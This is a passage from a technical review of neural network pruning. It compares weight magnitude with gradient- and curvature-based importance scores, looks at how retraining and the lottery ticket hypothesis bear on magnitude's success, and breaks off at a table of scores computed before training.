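Magnitude did worse in a smaller test, in which Molchanov and colleagues trained LeNet3, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, to sort small photographs into ten classes. They repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring filter or neuron and recomputed the scores, again without retraining, until the training loss reached 1.0. Over 50 training runs, magnitude did no better than random removal. Pruning by first-order or second-order scores removed nearly as many units as pruning by measured removal effects, and Optimal Brain Damage performed about as well. The 252 units in this test came from two different kinds of layer, which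 may have made their magnitudes especially hard to compare.

### Comparing components from different layers

A correlation over a whole network depends on how well a score ranks the components within each layer and how well it ranks the layers against each other. One ranking can be entirely right while the other is entirely wrong. In this invented example, components A to C belong to one layer and D to F to another.

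| Component | Removal effect | True rank | Rank by P | Rank by Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 11 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Score P reverses the order inside both layers, but its overall correlation is 0.54 because it ranks the correct layer higher. Score Q orders each layer perfectly, but has an overall correlation of −0.54.

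Similarly, the 2016 score's average correlation within a layer was nearly the same on ResNet-101 (0.586) as on VGG11-BN (0.581), so the large difference between those networks in the first table comes from comparisons across layers. On DenseNet-201, weight magnitude had a correlation of 0.737 within layers but only 0.300 overall. The gate score still had the highest correlation within layers on all three networks (0.870, 0.974 and 0.849), but its advantage over magnitude on DenseNet-201 was much smaller within layers than overall.

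The scales differ between layers because the layers have different dimensions. In VGG-16, a filter in the first layer has 27 weights and one in the last convolutional layer has 4,608. Standard initialisation makes individual weights smaller when a filter has more inputs, so ranking filters by average weight size tends to favour early layers. Molchanov and colleagues observed this bias in 2016. Their first-order score also had a scale problem, because it averages activation times gradient over all positions in a feature map, but removing the map removes the sum. At the usual image size, a map in the first layer of VGG-16 has 50,176 positions and one in the last convolutional layer has 196, so averaging shrinks the first layer's scores 256 times as much as the last layer's.

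On VGG-16 adapted to recognise birds, this first-order score had a correlation of 0.73 within layers but only 0.14 across them. The researchers then divided each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer, which raised the correlation across layers to 0.73. Magnitude correlated weakly throughout, at 0.27 within layers, 0.34 across them and 0.33 across them after the same rescaling.

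The results were different for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network.

| Score on AlexNet | Within a layer | All layers, raw | All layers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| First-order, 2016 version | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Here raw magnitude was far better than the raw first-order score over the whole network, and also better than the rescaled one. Rescaling gives every layer the same overall weight, so it discards differences in importance between layers. Keeping those differences evidently helped magnitude on AlexNet. Rescaling is riskier still in networks with *skip connections*, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. A layer that the signal can bypass may contribute very little, and Molchanov and colleagues report that the 2016 method fails in such networks.

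A score that estimates the full change in the loss doesn't need rescaling, because its values are all in the same unit. The gate score is one such score, since the slope for a gate sums the contributions of all positions. Optimal Brain Damage, which also estimates a change in the loss, had the highest raw correlation on AlexNet, 0.72.

Persand (2022), in *Improving Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks*, divides a score into four parts: what it measures, the formula it applies to each number, how it combines the results within a channel (a filter and its feature map), and how it scales them across layers. Some new combinations of existing parts outperformed the published scores, and Persand stresses the combining and scaling steps. Two scores that use the same Taylor formula can therefore rank channels very differently.

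### Where to measure the gradient

The accuracy of the first-order score depended heavily on where the gates were placed. In ResNet-18, Molchanov and colleagues placed the gates for the first convolution of each block either just after batch normalisation or just before it. Moving them before it cut the score's correlation with the damage done by removal from 0.955 to 0.275 in those layers. Adding curvature didn't solve the problem, as the second-order score's correlation fell from 0.968 to 0.376. Over all layers, the first-order score's correlation fell from 0.924 to 0.295, far below the 0.861 for plain weight magnitude.

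Batch normalisation probably explains this. During training, it subtracts a feature map's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. If a gate before it halves the map's values, the mean and standard deviation halve too, so the output stays the same. The loss therefore hardly changes, and its slope with respect to the gate stays close to zero, until the gate reaches zero and the signal disappears. If the gate comes after batch normalisation, this step can't undo the scaling.

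This account also fits the results of a variant that squares each image's gradient before averaging. The slopes for single images can be nonzero even if they cancel over the batch, and squaring prevents that cancellation. With the gate in the bad position, this variant still reached 0.642 in the first convolutions and 0.900 over all layers.

Cancellation also affects scores computed directly from weights. By the chain rule, the slope for a gate placed right after a filter equals the sum of weight times gradient over the filter's parameters. Suppose these products are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 for one filter and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for another. Squaring each filter's sum gives 0 and 0.09, so the second filter ranks higher. Squaring each product before adding gives 0.42 and 0.03, which reverses the ranking.

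Molchanov and colleagues found that the squared sum had a very low correlation with the removal effect for large groups of weights. For whole filters, they summed the squares instead, which gave a correlation of 0.874 on ResNet-101. This fix is odd because the signed sum is the correct first-order estimate for removing a whole filter. But when that sum is close to zero, noise can easily determine the ranking.

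Individual gradients can be nonzero even when their sum is near zero. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that zero gradients are rare in trained image networks. Adding the first-order term to a second-order score significantly improved pruning for some approximations of the curvature.

Optimal Brain Damage pruned ResNet-18 badly without retraining because of the sign of its scores, even though its correlation with the reference ranking was 0.901 over all layers. Molchanov and colleagues squared the scores to compute that correlation, since the reference ranking also used squares, but they pruned by the signed scores, as the original method prescribes. The sign makes no difference at a true minimum, but some curvatures in ResNet-18 were negative. The signed scores therefore predicted that removing filters with negative curvature would lower the loss, and ranked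 them first for removal. Some of these filters had large effects, and removing them made the network unstable.

### Removing many weights at once

Even a perfect ranking of weights by the damage from removing each one alone may be a poor guide to removing a large group. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, found that magnitude was the best score for choosing a large group to remove. The tests used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and most comparisons covered the 200 weights in its first layer. Every 50 training steps, Evci calculated the loss with some of these weights removed, then continued training with all of them in place.

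About 35% of the weights had a negative removal effect. Removing the two with the most negative effects lowered the loss throughout training. Removing the ten most negative lowered it early on, but after about 1,000 steps it began to raise the loss, sometimes by more than removing ten random weights did. The weights had come to depend on each other. A more accurate Taylor score would not have helped, because Evci had already measured the exact effect of removing each weight on its own.

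Evci then removed 160 of the 200 weights. Choosing them by signed score worked badly. Using the scores' absolute values worked much better, presumably because weights with little effect in either direction also matter less to other weights. Choosing by magnitude did the least damage for most of training and gave the most stable results.

This result is evidence for magnitude, but the test favored it. All the weights came from one layer, so the test did not require comparing magnitudes across layers, and the other scores were not recomputed as weights were removed. The test also removed 80% of the layer. *Selection Plateau and a Sparsity-Dependent Hierarchy of Pruning Features* predicts that third-order terms start to matter at roughly 75%, so the Taylor scores were probably outside the range where they are accurate.

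Recomputing the scores during pruning recovers part of the loss. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 without retraining, rankings computed only once did significantly worse than rankings updated after each step, even when the rankings used measured removal effects. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. Some blocks seemed harmful because removing each one alone raised accuracy, but this was no longer true once block 23 was gone, so the apparent harm came from an interaction with that block. As a result, one-shot and step-by-step pruning often chose different blocks. A score based on the similarity between a block's input and output hardly changed during pruning because it ignores most of these interactions.

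The alternative is to test whole sets. Molchanov and colleagues could try every combination of the 16 filters in LeNet3's first layer, and for small numbers of filters the best set was not significantly better than removing the least damaging filter at each step. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) reports a much larger gap for attention heads in ViT-B/16, an image transformer. Choosing heads by an exhaustive search over sets gave a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's output probabilities that was 61.6% to 81.3% lower than choosing them by a first-order score. The search was bound to do better on this measure because it minimised it directly, and part of the gap may come from errors in the first-order estimates rather than from interactions. Still, the gap leaves a lot of room for improvement over scoring heads one by one.

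### Tests on transformers

Transformers use a different kind of normalisation from the older image networks and have a skip connection in every layer, and both differences affect these comparisons. The evidence so far is mixed, partly because researchers have used "size" to mean different things.

Weight size matched damage well in *GatePrune* (2025), which scores the 40 attention layers of LLaMA-13B, a language model, using only the weights that determine which parts of the text each layer attends to. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the damage from removing each layer's attention, measured by *perplexity*, a transformed version of the loss that rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. This supports using a weights-only score to choose among 40 whole layers, a much coarser task than ranking thousands of neurons.

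In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) scored each component by passing its output through the weights that later layers apply to it and measuring how large or how variable the result was. To test the score, they subtracted the component's output from the input to later layers and recorded the change in perplexity. In five language models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, the average within-layer rank correlation between the score and the change in perplexity was between 0.72 and 0.96.

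Taking into account the weights that read a signal answers one of Mozer and Smolensky's objections to magnitude, that a strong signal may go to units that barely use it. But Chen and colleagues' test was fairly easy, because they chose five components per layer, spread across the range of scores. Such components are easier to rank than a full set with many near-ties.

The least favourable result for weight magnitude comes from Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, who removed many rows of weights at once from five language models. Each row produces one output number of a layer. They ranked the rows of all layers together, set the lowest-scoring share to zero and did no retraining. Weight magnitude and mean activation did far worse than two methods that trace the model's output back to its parts. One of these, integrated gradients, averages gradients along a path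 instead of using the gradient at a single point. The other, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output among the components layer by layer.

Removing 30% of the rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B gave a perplexity of 98 when the rows were chosen using integrated gradients, 830 using relevance propagation and 139,874 using mean activation. Combining the first two methods lowered perplexity to 66, but the model was still badly damaged, with an average accuracy of 0.392 on eight tasks. The size-based scores gave about 0.28, roughly the accuracy of guessing.

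In this test, unlike Evci's, sensitivity scores held up better than magnitude when many components were removed at once. But the test also required comparisons between layers, and a control experiment suggests how much those mattered. Eswar and colleagues removed the same number of rows from each layer as they had with integrated gradients, but picked the rows at random. Perplexity was 1,301, so the allocation across layers alone was about a hundred times better than mean activation, and choosing rows within layers by integrated gradients improved the result about another thirteenfold. With the allocation from relevance propagation, removing random rows gave a perplexity of 459, lower than the 830 from removing the rows that method selected.

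## Why does magnitude pruning do well once the network is retrained?

In most of the tests so far, weight magnitude predicted the damage from removal less accurately than good sensitivity scores did. Yet Laurent and colleagues observed in 2020 that the best methods for removing individual weights typically relied on magnitude, and *Sparsity in Deep Learning* ranks it among the simplest and most effective selection schemes. The damage tests kept the remaining weights fixed, but engineers usually retrain them, which can erase the advantage of a more accurate score.

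### How magnitude became the standard

Magnitude pruning dates from 1989, according to *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, but it became popular much later. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the rest. This cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Without retraining, they could remove only about half of AlexNet's weights before accuracy fell. Retraining AlexNet took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for the original training.

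Han and colleagues first pruned each layer alone to see how quickly accuracy dropped, and then gave the more sensitive layers lower thresholds. They therefore used sensitivity to set how much to remove from each layer, and magnitude only to choose which weights to remove within it. This avoided using magnitude to compare weights in different layers, where it is often weakest as a measure of importance.

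They also found an early sign that the best choice before retraining may not be the best one after it. Training with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights gave better accuracy right after pruning than weight decay, which penalises their squares, but weight decay did better after retraining.

Later comparisons strengthened magnitude's reputation, although few of them tested it against sensitivity scores. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) reports over 4,000 experiments on a translation model and ResNet-50, comparing magnitude pruning with two methods that learn during training which weights to drop. On the translation model, magnitude did best at high levels of pruning, even though it removed the same share of weights from every layer and the other methods could vary the share by layer. On ResNet-50, one of the other methods matched magnitude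 at most levels and beat it at the highest, while the other never produced a usable pruned network.

In *Is Complexity Required for Neural Network Pruning?*, Gupta, Camci and colleagues applied a single magnitude threshold to a whole ResNet-50. After they removed 80% of the weights and retrained, its accuracy was 76.84%, compared with 77.0% before pruning and 76.19% for the best rival method. On a smaller task, with 90% of the weights removed, magnitude pruning reached 96.30%, compared with 95.49% for SNIP, which multiplies each weight by its gradient. But SNIP computes its scores before training begins, so the difference in accuracy may not be due to the scores alone.

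Nowak, Grooten and colleagues (2023) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them*. They trained networks that stay sparse throughout while the algorithm repeatedly removes some connections and grows others, and changed only the score used for removal. Most scores, including some that use gradients, performed about equally well. Magnitude was usually best when very few weights remained.

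These results show that magnitude pruning works, but not how it generally ranks against the alternatives. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* covers 81 papers, which used 49 datasets and 132 network designs between them. A quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one.

### The same networks before and after retraining

Laurent and colleagues measured both the immediate damage and the final accuracy on three networks. A small network classified handwritten digits (MNIST), while VGG11 and an 18-layer residual network sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They compared magnitude with the score that uses both the gradient and the curvature term, recomputed over 140 small pruning steps. They then retrained each network for as long as they had originally trained it. The table gives averages over five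 runs, using the best step-size penalty for each score and measure.

| | Digits network | VGG11 | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | 98.85% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Change in loss, magnitude | 2.02 | 1.84 | 2.23 |
| Change in loss, second-order score | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| Added error before retraining, magnitude | 72.1 points | 56.2 points | 74.1 points |
| Added error before retraining, second-order score | 15.2 points | 5.9 points | 21.5 points |
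| Added error after retraining, magnitude | 2.4 points | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Added error after retraining, second-order score | 1.9 points | −0.1 points | 0.2 points |

Before retraining, the second-order score roughly halved the change in loss on every network compared with magnitude pruning. On VGG11, it also kept the error within about 6 points of the original, while the network pruned by magnitude misclassified about two-thirds of the photographs. After retraining, the error rates from the two methods were within half a point of each other on all three networks. On the two photograph networks, the difference in training loss disappeared within one pass through the training data.

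Laurent and colleagues then pooled all their runs, which varied in number of steps and penalty, and correlated the change in loss right after pruning with the added error after retraining. The rank correlation was 0.67 for the digits network, 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for the residual network. A small change in loss was a good sign of low error after retraining on the easiest task, but a weak one on the other two. Trying nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay for the retraining didn't raise the correlation.

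The amount of pruning also matters, because a benchmark can separate the scores only somewhere between light pruning that retraining can repair and pruning so heavy that the network fails. Retraining restored VGG11's original accuracy after the researchers removed 89.3% of its weights, but accuracy fell to chance when they removed 98.6%, whichever score they used.

But retraining cannot repair everything. When Laurent and colleagues removed weights at random across the whole network, the digits network still had an error of 47% after retraining, and the two photograph networks could not recover at all. So magnitude pruning preserves something that retraining depends on, even though its networks misclassified most images before retraining.

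### Correlating measured damage with final accuracy

The second-order score only estimates the damage from pruning, so an exact measurement might predict the final accuracy better. Feng and colleagues tested this by measuring the loss itself after pruning. They trained 37,000 models in total, starting with a tiny digit classifier that had ten filters in each layer. There are only 252 ways to remove half of ten filters, so they could try them all and record each network's accuracy after retraining. The next table gives Kendall's coefficient between the loss right after pruning and the accuracy after retraining. It should be clearly negative if a higher loss leads to a lower accuracy.

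| Filters removed from one layer | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| 50% | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.24 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

The damage predicted the outcome well when the researchers lightly pruned a single layer, but the coefficient was only −0.14 when they removed half of all three layers. The relationship was also weaker on harder datasets and in deeper or wider versions of the network.

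On larger networks, the relationship was nearly absent. The coefficients were 0.02 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.19 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. On VGG-19, 71% of the pruned networks ended up more accurate than the one with the lowest loss after pruning. On the other two networks, only 25% and 37% did.

These larger networks have far too many filter sets to try them all, so Feng and colleagues sampled sets at random, removing half of the filters in each pruned layer. Nearly all random sets of that size do severe damage, which makes the test weak. It is weakest for an image transformer, ViT-B/16, for which they retrained ten pruned versions. Right after pruning, the losses were between 6.977 and 7.071. A network that gave all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability would have a loss of 6.91, so all ten versions were slightly worse than uniform guessing, and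 the order of their losses could hardly have meant much. The test shows that damage doesn't help to choose among badly damaged networks, but leaves open whether it helps among the much less damaged ones that a good score can find. Laurent and colleagues did include such networks and also found weak correlations on photographs, which makes the overall conclusion more credible.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict accuracy after retraining, using ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Kendall's coefficient was −0.006 for the total magnitude of the removed weights and 0.046 for their first-order score. They read the signs as favouring magnitude over the first-order score, but neither coefficient was statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.91 and 0.39), so neither score predicted the outcome. Magnitude may do well after retraining mainly because no score predicts the final accuracy.

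The pruned networks' accuracy after only 10% of the usual retraining was much more informative, and correlated strongly with their accuracy after full retraining. This suggests that networks recover more easily from losing some sets of filters than others, and that these sets can't be identified from the loss right after pruning.

### The architecture that pruning leaves behind

If retraining can recover most of what pruning destroys, the surviving weights may matter less than the pruned network's architecture. To test this, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, took the architectures that several pruning methods had produced, replaced the surviving weights with new random ones, and trained the networks from scratch.

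For structured pruning, training the pruned architecture from scratch worked as well as retraining the surviving weights, and often better. One pruned ResNet-34 reached 72.56% on ImageNet after ordinary retraining. The same architecture reached 72.77% when trained from scratch for as many passes through the data as the original network, and 73.03% with a longer schedule that made up for its smaller size. Many structured methods remove a fixed share of the filters in each layer, so the resulting architecture is the same whichever score is used. If architecture is what matters, networks pruned with different scores must perform equally well after retraining. This would also help explain the near-zero correlations in Feng and colleagues' experiments, because all the pruned versions of each network had the same shape.

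Scores can still differ in how much they remove from each layer. Liu and colleagues examined a method that ranks all the filters of VGG-16 by their batch-normalisation scale. When it removed 60% of the filters, it kept all 128 in the fourth layer but only about 48 of the 512 in the eleventh. When trained from scratch, such architectures used a fifth as many weights as evenly pruned ones to reach the same accuracy. On residual networks, the method tended to prune the layers almost evenly, and the advantage disappeared.

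The pattern is different in unstructured pruning, where engineers remove individual weights. With 60% of its weights pruned, ResNet-50 reached 76.09% accuracy on ImageNet after ordinary retraining but only 74.91% after the longer training from scratch. Gale and colleagues also found that sparse networks trained from scratch could not match those pruned during training. So the inherited weights help in unstructured pruning, and architecture alone cannot explain why magnitude does well there.

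### Do different scores remove the same filters?

Scores would also tie if they selected the same filters. *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) found that several popular scores based on weight size do this. One adds up the absolute weights of a filter, another takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and two more measure how far the filter is from the others in its layer. Within most layers, the rank correlations between these scores were above 0.9. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the roughly bell-shaped distribution of a layer's trained weights around zero, which makes the scores nearly proportional to each other.

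Feng and colleagues cite this result to explain why different pruning criteria perform alike, but it mostly concerns different ways of measuring magnitude. When Huang and colleagues compared magnitude with first-order scores, batch-normalisation scales and activation scores, the agreement varied from layer to layer and was often weak. In some layers, one version of the first-order score agreed closely with magnitude but not with another version. Overlap can therefore explain why one norm does as well as another, but it at best partly explains ties between magnitude and sensitivity. It can't be the main explanation in Laurent and colleagues' experiments, because the damage from pruning differed too much between scores for them to have chosen nearly the same weights.

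Huang and colleagues also looked at layers in which all the filters have similar scores. They removed 10% or 20% of the filters in each layer at random, retrained the network, and repeated this 20 times. The best and worst runs differed by up to 1.91 percentage points in accuracy, and they concluded that the scores may not really represent importance. Much of this spread may be noise from the retraining. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of a pruned VGG-19 on the same dataset had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points between runs, and 20 runs with that much variation would typically span about 1.1 points.

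### How training makes small weights less important

The remaining explanations concern how training can make a weight's size reflect its usefulness. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so a weight can stay large only if a gradient pushes it the other way. With the settings that Laurent and colleagues used for their residual network, a weight that never received a gradient would shrink to less than a millionth of its starting size.

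In Han and colleagues' digit classifier, the first-layer weights that survived magnitude pruning were mostly those attached to pixels near the centre of the image, where the digits are. Pixels near the edge are almost always blank, so their weights receive little gradient, and removing them does almost no harm. With repeated pruning, a neuron can lose all its incoming connections. It then no longer influences the loss, so its outgoing weights receive no useful gradient and shrink during retraining until the next round removes them. Retraining therefore repairs damage and also updates the magnitudes that the next round uses.

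Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework for Analyzing Network Pruning*, found a more general link between size and sensitivity. Suppose training moves the weights continuously down the gradient, without weight decay. Each weight w then changes at the rate −g, where g is its gradient, and its square changes at the rate −2gw. Apart from the factor of 2 and the sign, this is the first-order score, so pruning by that score removes the weights whose squares are changing most slowly. Both methods therefore tend to remove a small weight that has stopped changing, but if the weight is large, magnitude pruning keeps it and first-order pruning removes it.

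Weight decay can remove this disagreement. If training minimises the loss plus ½λw² for every weight, it converges where g = −λw. The first-order estimate of the removal effect, −gw, is then λw², which ranks the weights exactly as magnitude does. Magnitude can still be an inaccurate measure of damage, because λ is usually small (0.0005 in Laurent and colleagues' networks) and the curvature term can be much larger. Pruning those networks by magnitude did about twice as much damage as pruning by the second-order score, even though they were trained with weight decay. Weight decay helps explain why magnitude is a reasonable score, but not why its disadvantage disappears after retraining.

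Magnitude pruning may also better preserve a network's ability to learn. Lubana and Dick pruned three image networks during their first few passes through the data and then finished the training. Pruning by magnitude gave higher final accuracy than pruning by the first-order score in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the magnitude-pruned networks learned faster. Lubana and Dick argue that large weights have contributed most to lowering the loss, so a network that keeps them makes faster progress. These networks were barely trained when they were pruned, so the result may not hold for fully trained ones.

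The explanation with the most direct support is that retraining repairs the damage from pruning, because Laurent and colleagues saw the difference between the scores disappear during retraining. In structured pruning, the importance of architecture explains much of the rest.

### What accuracy after retraining measures

Retraining lets the remaining weights make up for the deleted ones, as the adjustment in Optimal Brain Surgeon does. Accuracy after retraining therefore measures how well the network can learn to do without the deleted weights, not how much it relied on them before pruning.

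A tie after retraining is therefore not evidence that magnitude identifies the components a trained network relies on. On VGG11, the two scores finished within 0.3 points of each other, but removing the weights magnitude selected had lowered the original network's accuracy by 56 points, compared with 6 points for the other set. Feng and colleagues' results show that the removal effect is a poor predictor of what a network can relearn, but they don't undermine it as a measure of causal importance. Without retraining, loss-based scores still beat magnitude.

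Failure to recover after retraining is more informative than recovery, because it suggests that the remaining components could not easily learn to replace what the removed ones provided. Hassibi and Stork saw this in their XOR network, which did not recover from magnitude pruning even when retrained. But recovery also depends on the length and learning rate of the retraining, and a failure doesn't show what the removed components were doing.

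Benchmarks could serve both purposes by also reporting the loss before retraining. Laurent and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper that had done so, so most of the published evidence for magnitude pruning does not directly measure the removal effect. Large language models are a better source of evidence because engineers often prune them without retraining.

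## What do lottery tickets show about weight magnitude?

Ordinary retraining starts from the values that the surviving weights learned in the full network, so those values could explain why magnitude pruning works. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) pruned trained networks by magnitude, but reset the surviving weights to their original random values before retraining. Several of these smaller networks learned at least as well as the full networks had, so a weight's size at the end of training can help identify which weights to train from the start.

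### The hypothesis and the procedure

The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone from the same starting weights, reaches at least the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin call this subnetwork a *winning ticket*. If θ₀ is the list of starting weights and m is a mask with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight removed, the ticket is m ⊙ θ₀, their product weight by weight.

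They found tickets by *iterative magnitude pruning*:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest 20% of the remaining weights.
4. Reset the other weights to their saved starting values.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network.

After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, which is 21% after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. Step 4 discards the weights' learned values, so only the mask carries over to the next round.

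In a digit classifier with 266,000 weights, tickets with 21% of the weights reached their lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Tickets with 13.5% of the weights were the most accurate, at just over 0.3 percentage points above the full network, and tickets with 3.6% matched the full network's accuracy. In three small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, the best tickets were 3.3 to 3.5 points more accurate than the full networks.

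As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random starting values. With 21% of the digit classifier's weights, the ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as this control and was half a percentage point more accurate, so the mask alone was not enough. The ticket's weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they did not simply start close to their final values.

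### Why larger networks needed rewinding

The procedure failed on deeper networks at their usual learning rates, where tickets did no better than the same masks with new starting values. It worked only when the researchers lowered the learning rate or raised it gradually at the start of training.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, linked the failure to the random order in which training presents the examples. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting point with different orders, then mixed the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. The network is *stable* if the error stays low for every mixture, which means both copies have reached the same low-error region. A rise in error for some mixtures means the different orders led the copies to different regions. Heavily pruned networks matched the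 full network's accuracy only when they were stable.

The first four columns of numbers below are test accuracies in percent, with all tickets reset to their original starting values. The last column gives the point in training from which the tickets were stable.

| Network | Full | Ticket | Random mask | Ticket's mask, new values | Stable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 98.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 97.5 | the start |
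| VGG-16 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 91.0 | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 75.5 | 3.5% |

The remedy was *rewinding*, which resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of their starting values. Once the researchers rewound to about the point where the tickets became stable, the tickets matched the full networks. Networks with random masks or new starting values did not match them at any rewinding point. In larger networks, then, the mask helped only when combined with weights that had already been trained a little.

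Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, also tried *learning rate rewinding*, which keeps the final weights and restarts only the learning rate schedule. Both kinds of rewinding gave better accuracy than fine-tuning at a small fixed learning rate. Neither finds a winning ticket in the original sense, because training no longer begins from random weights.

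### What does the final magnitude pick out?

A weight can end up large because it started large or because training made it grow. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) compared nine rules for choosing the mask. Three of the rules would each keep a different one of these invented weights.

| Weight | Start | End | Final size | Increase in size | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
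| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.4** | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | **0.6** |

In four small image networks, keeping the weights that grew most in magnitude during training worked as well as keeping those with the largest final magnitude, and sometimes significantly better. Keeping the weights that moved farthest from their starting values could also match the full network's performance. So final magnitude is one of several workable rules, and it seems to work partly because it reflects which weights grew during training.

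The values assigned to the removed weights also affected accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues froze these weights at their starting values instead of at zero, accuracy was lower except at high levels of pruning. They suspected that most of the removed weights had been shrinking during training, so setting them to zero completed that change. To check, they set a removed weight to zero only if it had shrunk, and otherwise froze it at its starting value. This was as accurate as setting every removed weight to zero when pruning was light, and more accurate when pruning was heavy.

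If masking has some of the same effect as training, a mask should improve an untrained network. An untrained digit classifier is right about 10% of the time. Applying a mask that keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes after training raised its accuracy to nearly 40%. Also requiring that each kept weight have the same sign before and after training raised it to 80%. Replacing the starting values with a constant of the same sign gave best accuracies of 86% on digits and 41% on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues call such masks *supermasks*.

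The constants worked because signs matter more than sizes. The researchers gave the kept weights new random values, shuffled their starting values among them, or set each one to plus or minus a constant. The resulting networks all trained worse than the original ticket, but they trained as well as it did when each weight kept its original sign. Final magnitude was therefore a good rule for choosing which weights to keep, even though their starting magnitudes hardly mattered.

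These were small networks, and a later study of larger ones found that copying the signs was not enough. Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find A Winning Sign*, trace that failure to the normalisation layers, whose scale factors are nearly always positive, so their signs carry almost no information. They changed the training so that the pruned network also worked with these layers at their starting values, then copied only its mask and signs to a ResNet-50 with new random weights. With 27% of the weights, this network reached 74.65% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.48% for the network that supplied the signs and 75.26% for the full one. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) also reports the reverse test. With a learned mask, learned signs and random magnitudes were enough for successful training. Learned magnitudes, which are all that a ranking by absolute size uses, barely improved on a random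 start when the signs were random.

### What the mask encodes

Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked how a mask made after training can help a network rewound almost to the start of training. They compared the solutions from successive rounds of pruning in three residual networks. At higher levels of pruning, a round succeeded only if its solution lay in the same low-error region as the previous round's, with no rise in error on the straight line between them. A mask confines training to networks in which certain weights are zero. A good mask still allows some networks in the low-error region, and training from the rewound weights reaches them again.

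This also explains why pruning has to proceed in rounds. Paul and colleagues treated the error as a quadratic bowl and used a result on random subspaces to estimate how much one round can remove. Their condition can be rearranged as

largest removable share ≈ average over all directions i of 1 / (1 + λᵢR² / 2ε).

Here λᵢ is the curvature in direction i, and ε is the rise in error we are willing to accept. R is the distance pruning moves the network, equal to the square root of the sum of the squared removed weights. Moving that far in direction i would raise the error by λᵢR²/2. A direction where that rise is a tenth of ε contributes 0.91 to the average, and one where it is nine times ε contributes 0.10. A flat landscape therefore allows more pruning. In these networks the landscape became steeper with each round, so the share that could be pruned shrank.

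Magnitude enters the formula through R, because removing the smallest weights minimizes R for a given number of removals. The estimate predicted well when random pruning would fail, but magnitude pruning sometimes succeeded beyond the estimated limit, so a small R was not its only advantage. The smallest weights also lay in flatter directions than randomly chosen weights. Final magnitude in these networks therefore carried some of the curvature information that Optimal Brain Damage computes explicitly. Paul and colleagues leave open why small weights tend to lie in flatter directions.

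They also found that both kinds of rewinding produced new small weights for the next round to remove, while fine-tuning at a low learning rate produced fewer. After fine-tuning, the next round had to remove larger weights, which moved the network too far.

### Scores computed before training

Finding a ticket by iterative pruning takes many training runs, so researchers have looked for scores they can use to choose the mask before training. Three well-known scores use these formulas, where g is the gradient of the loss and H is its Hessian.

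| Method | Score of weight q | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | \|g_q w_q\| | Lowest scores |
| GraSP | −w_q (Hg)_q | Highest scores |
| SynFlow | \|w_q ∂R/∂w_q\| | Lowest scores, in 100 steps |

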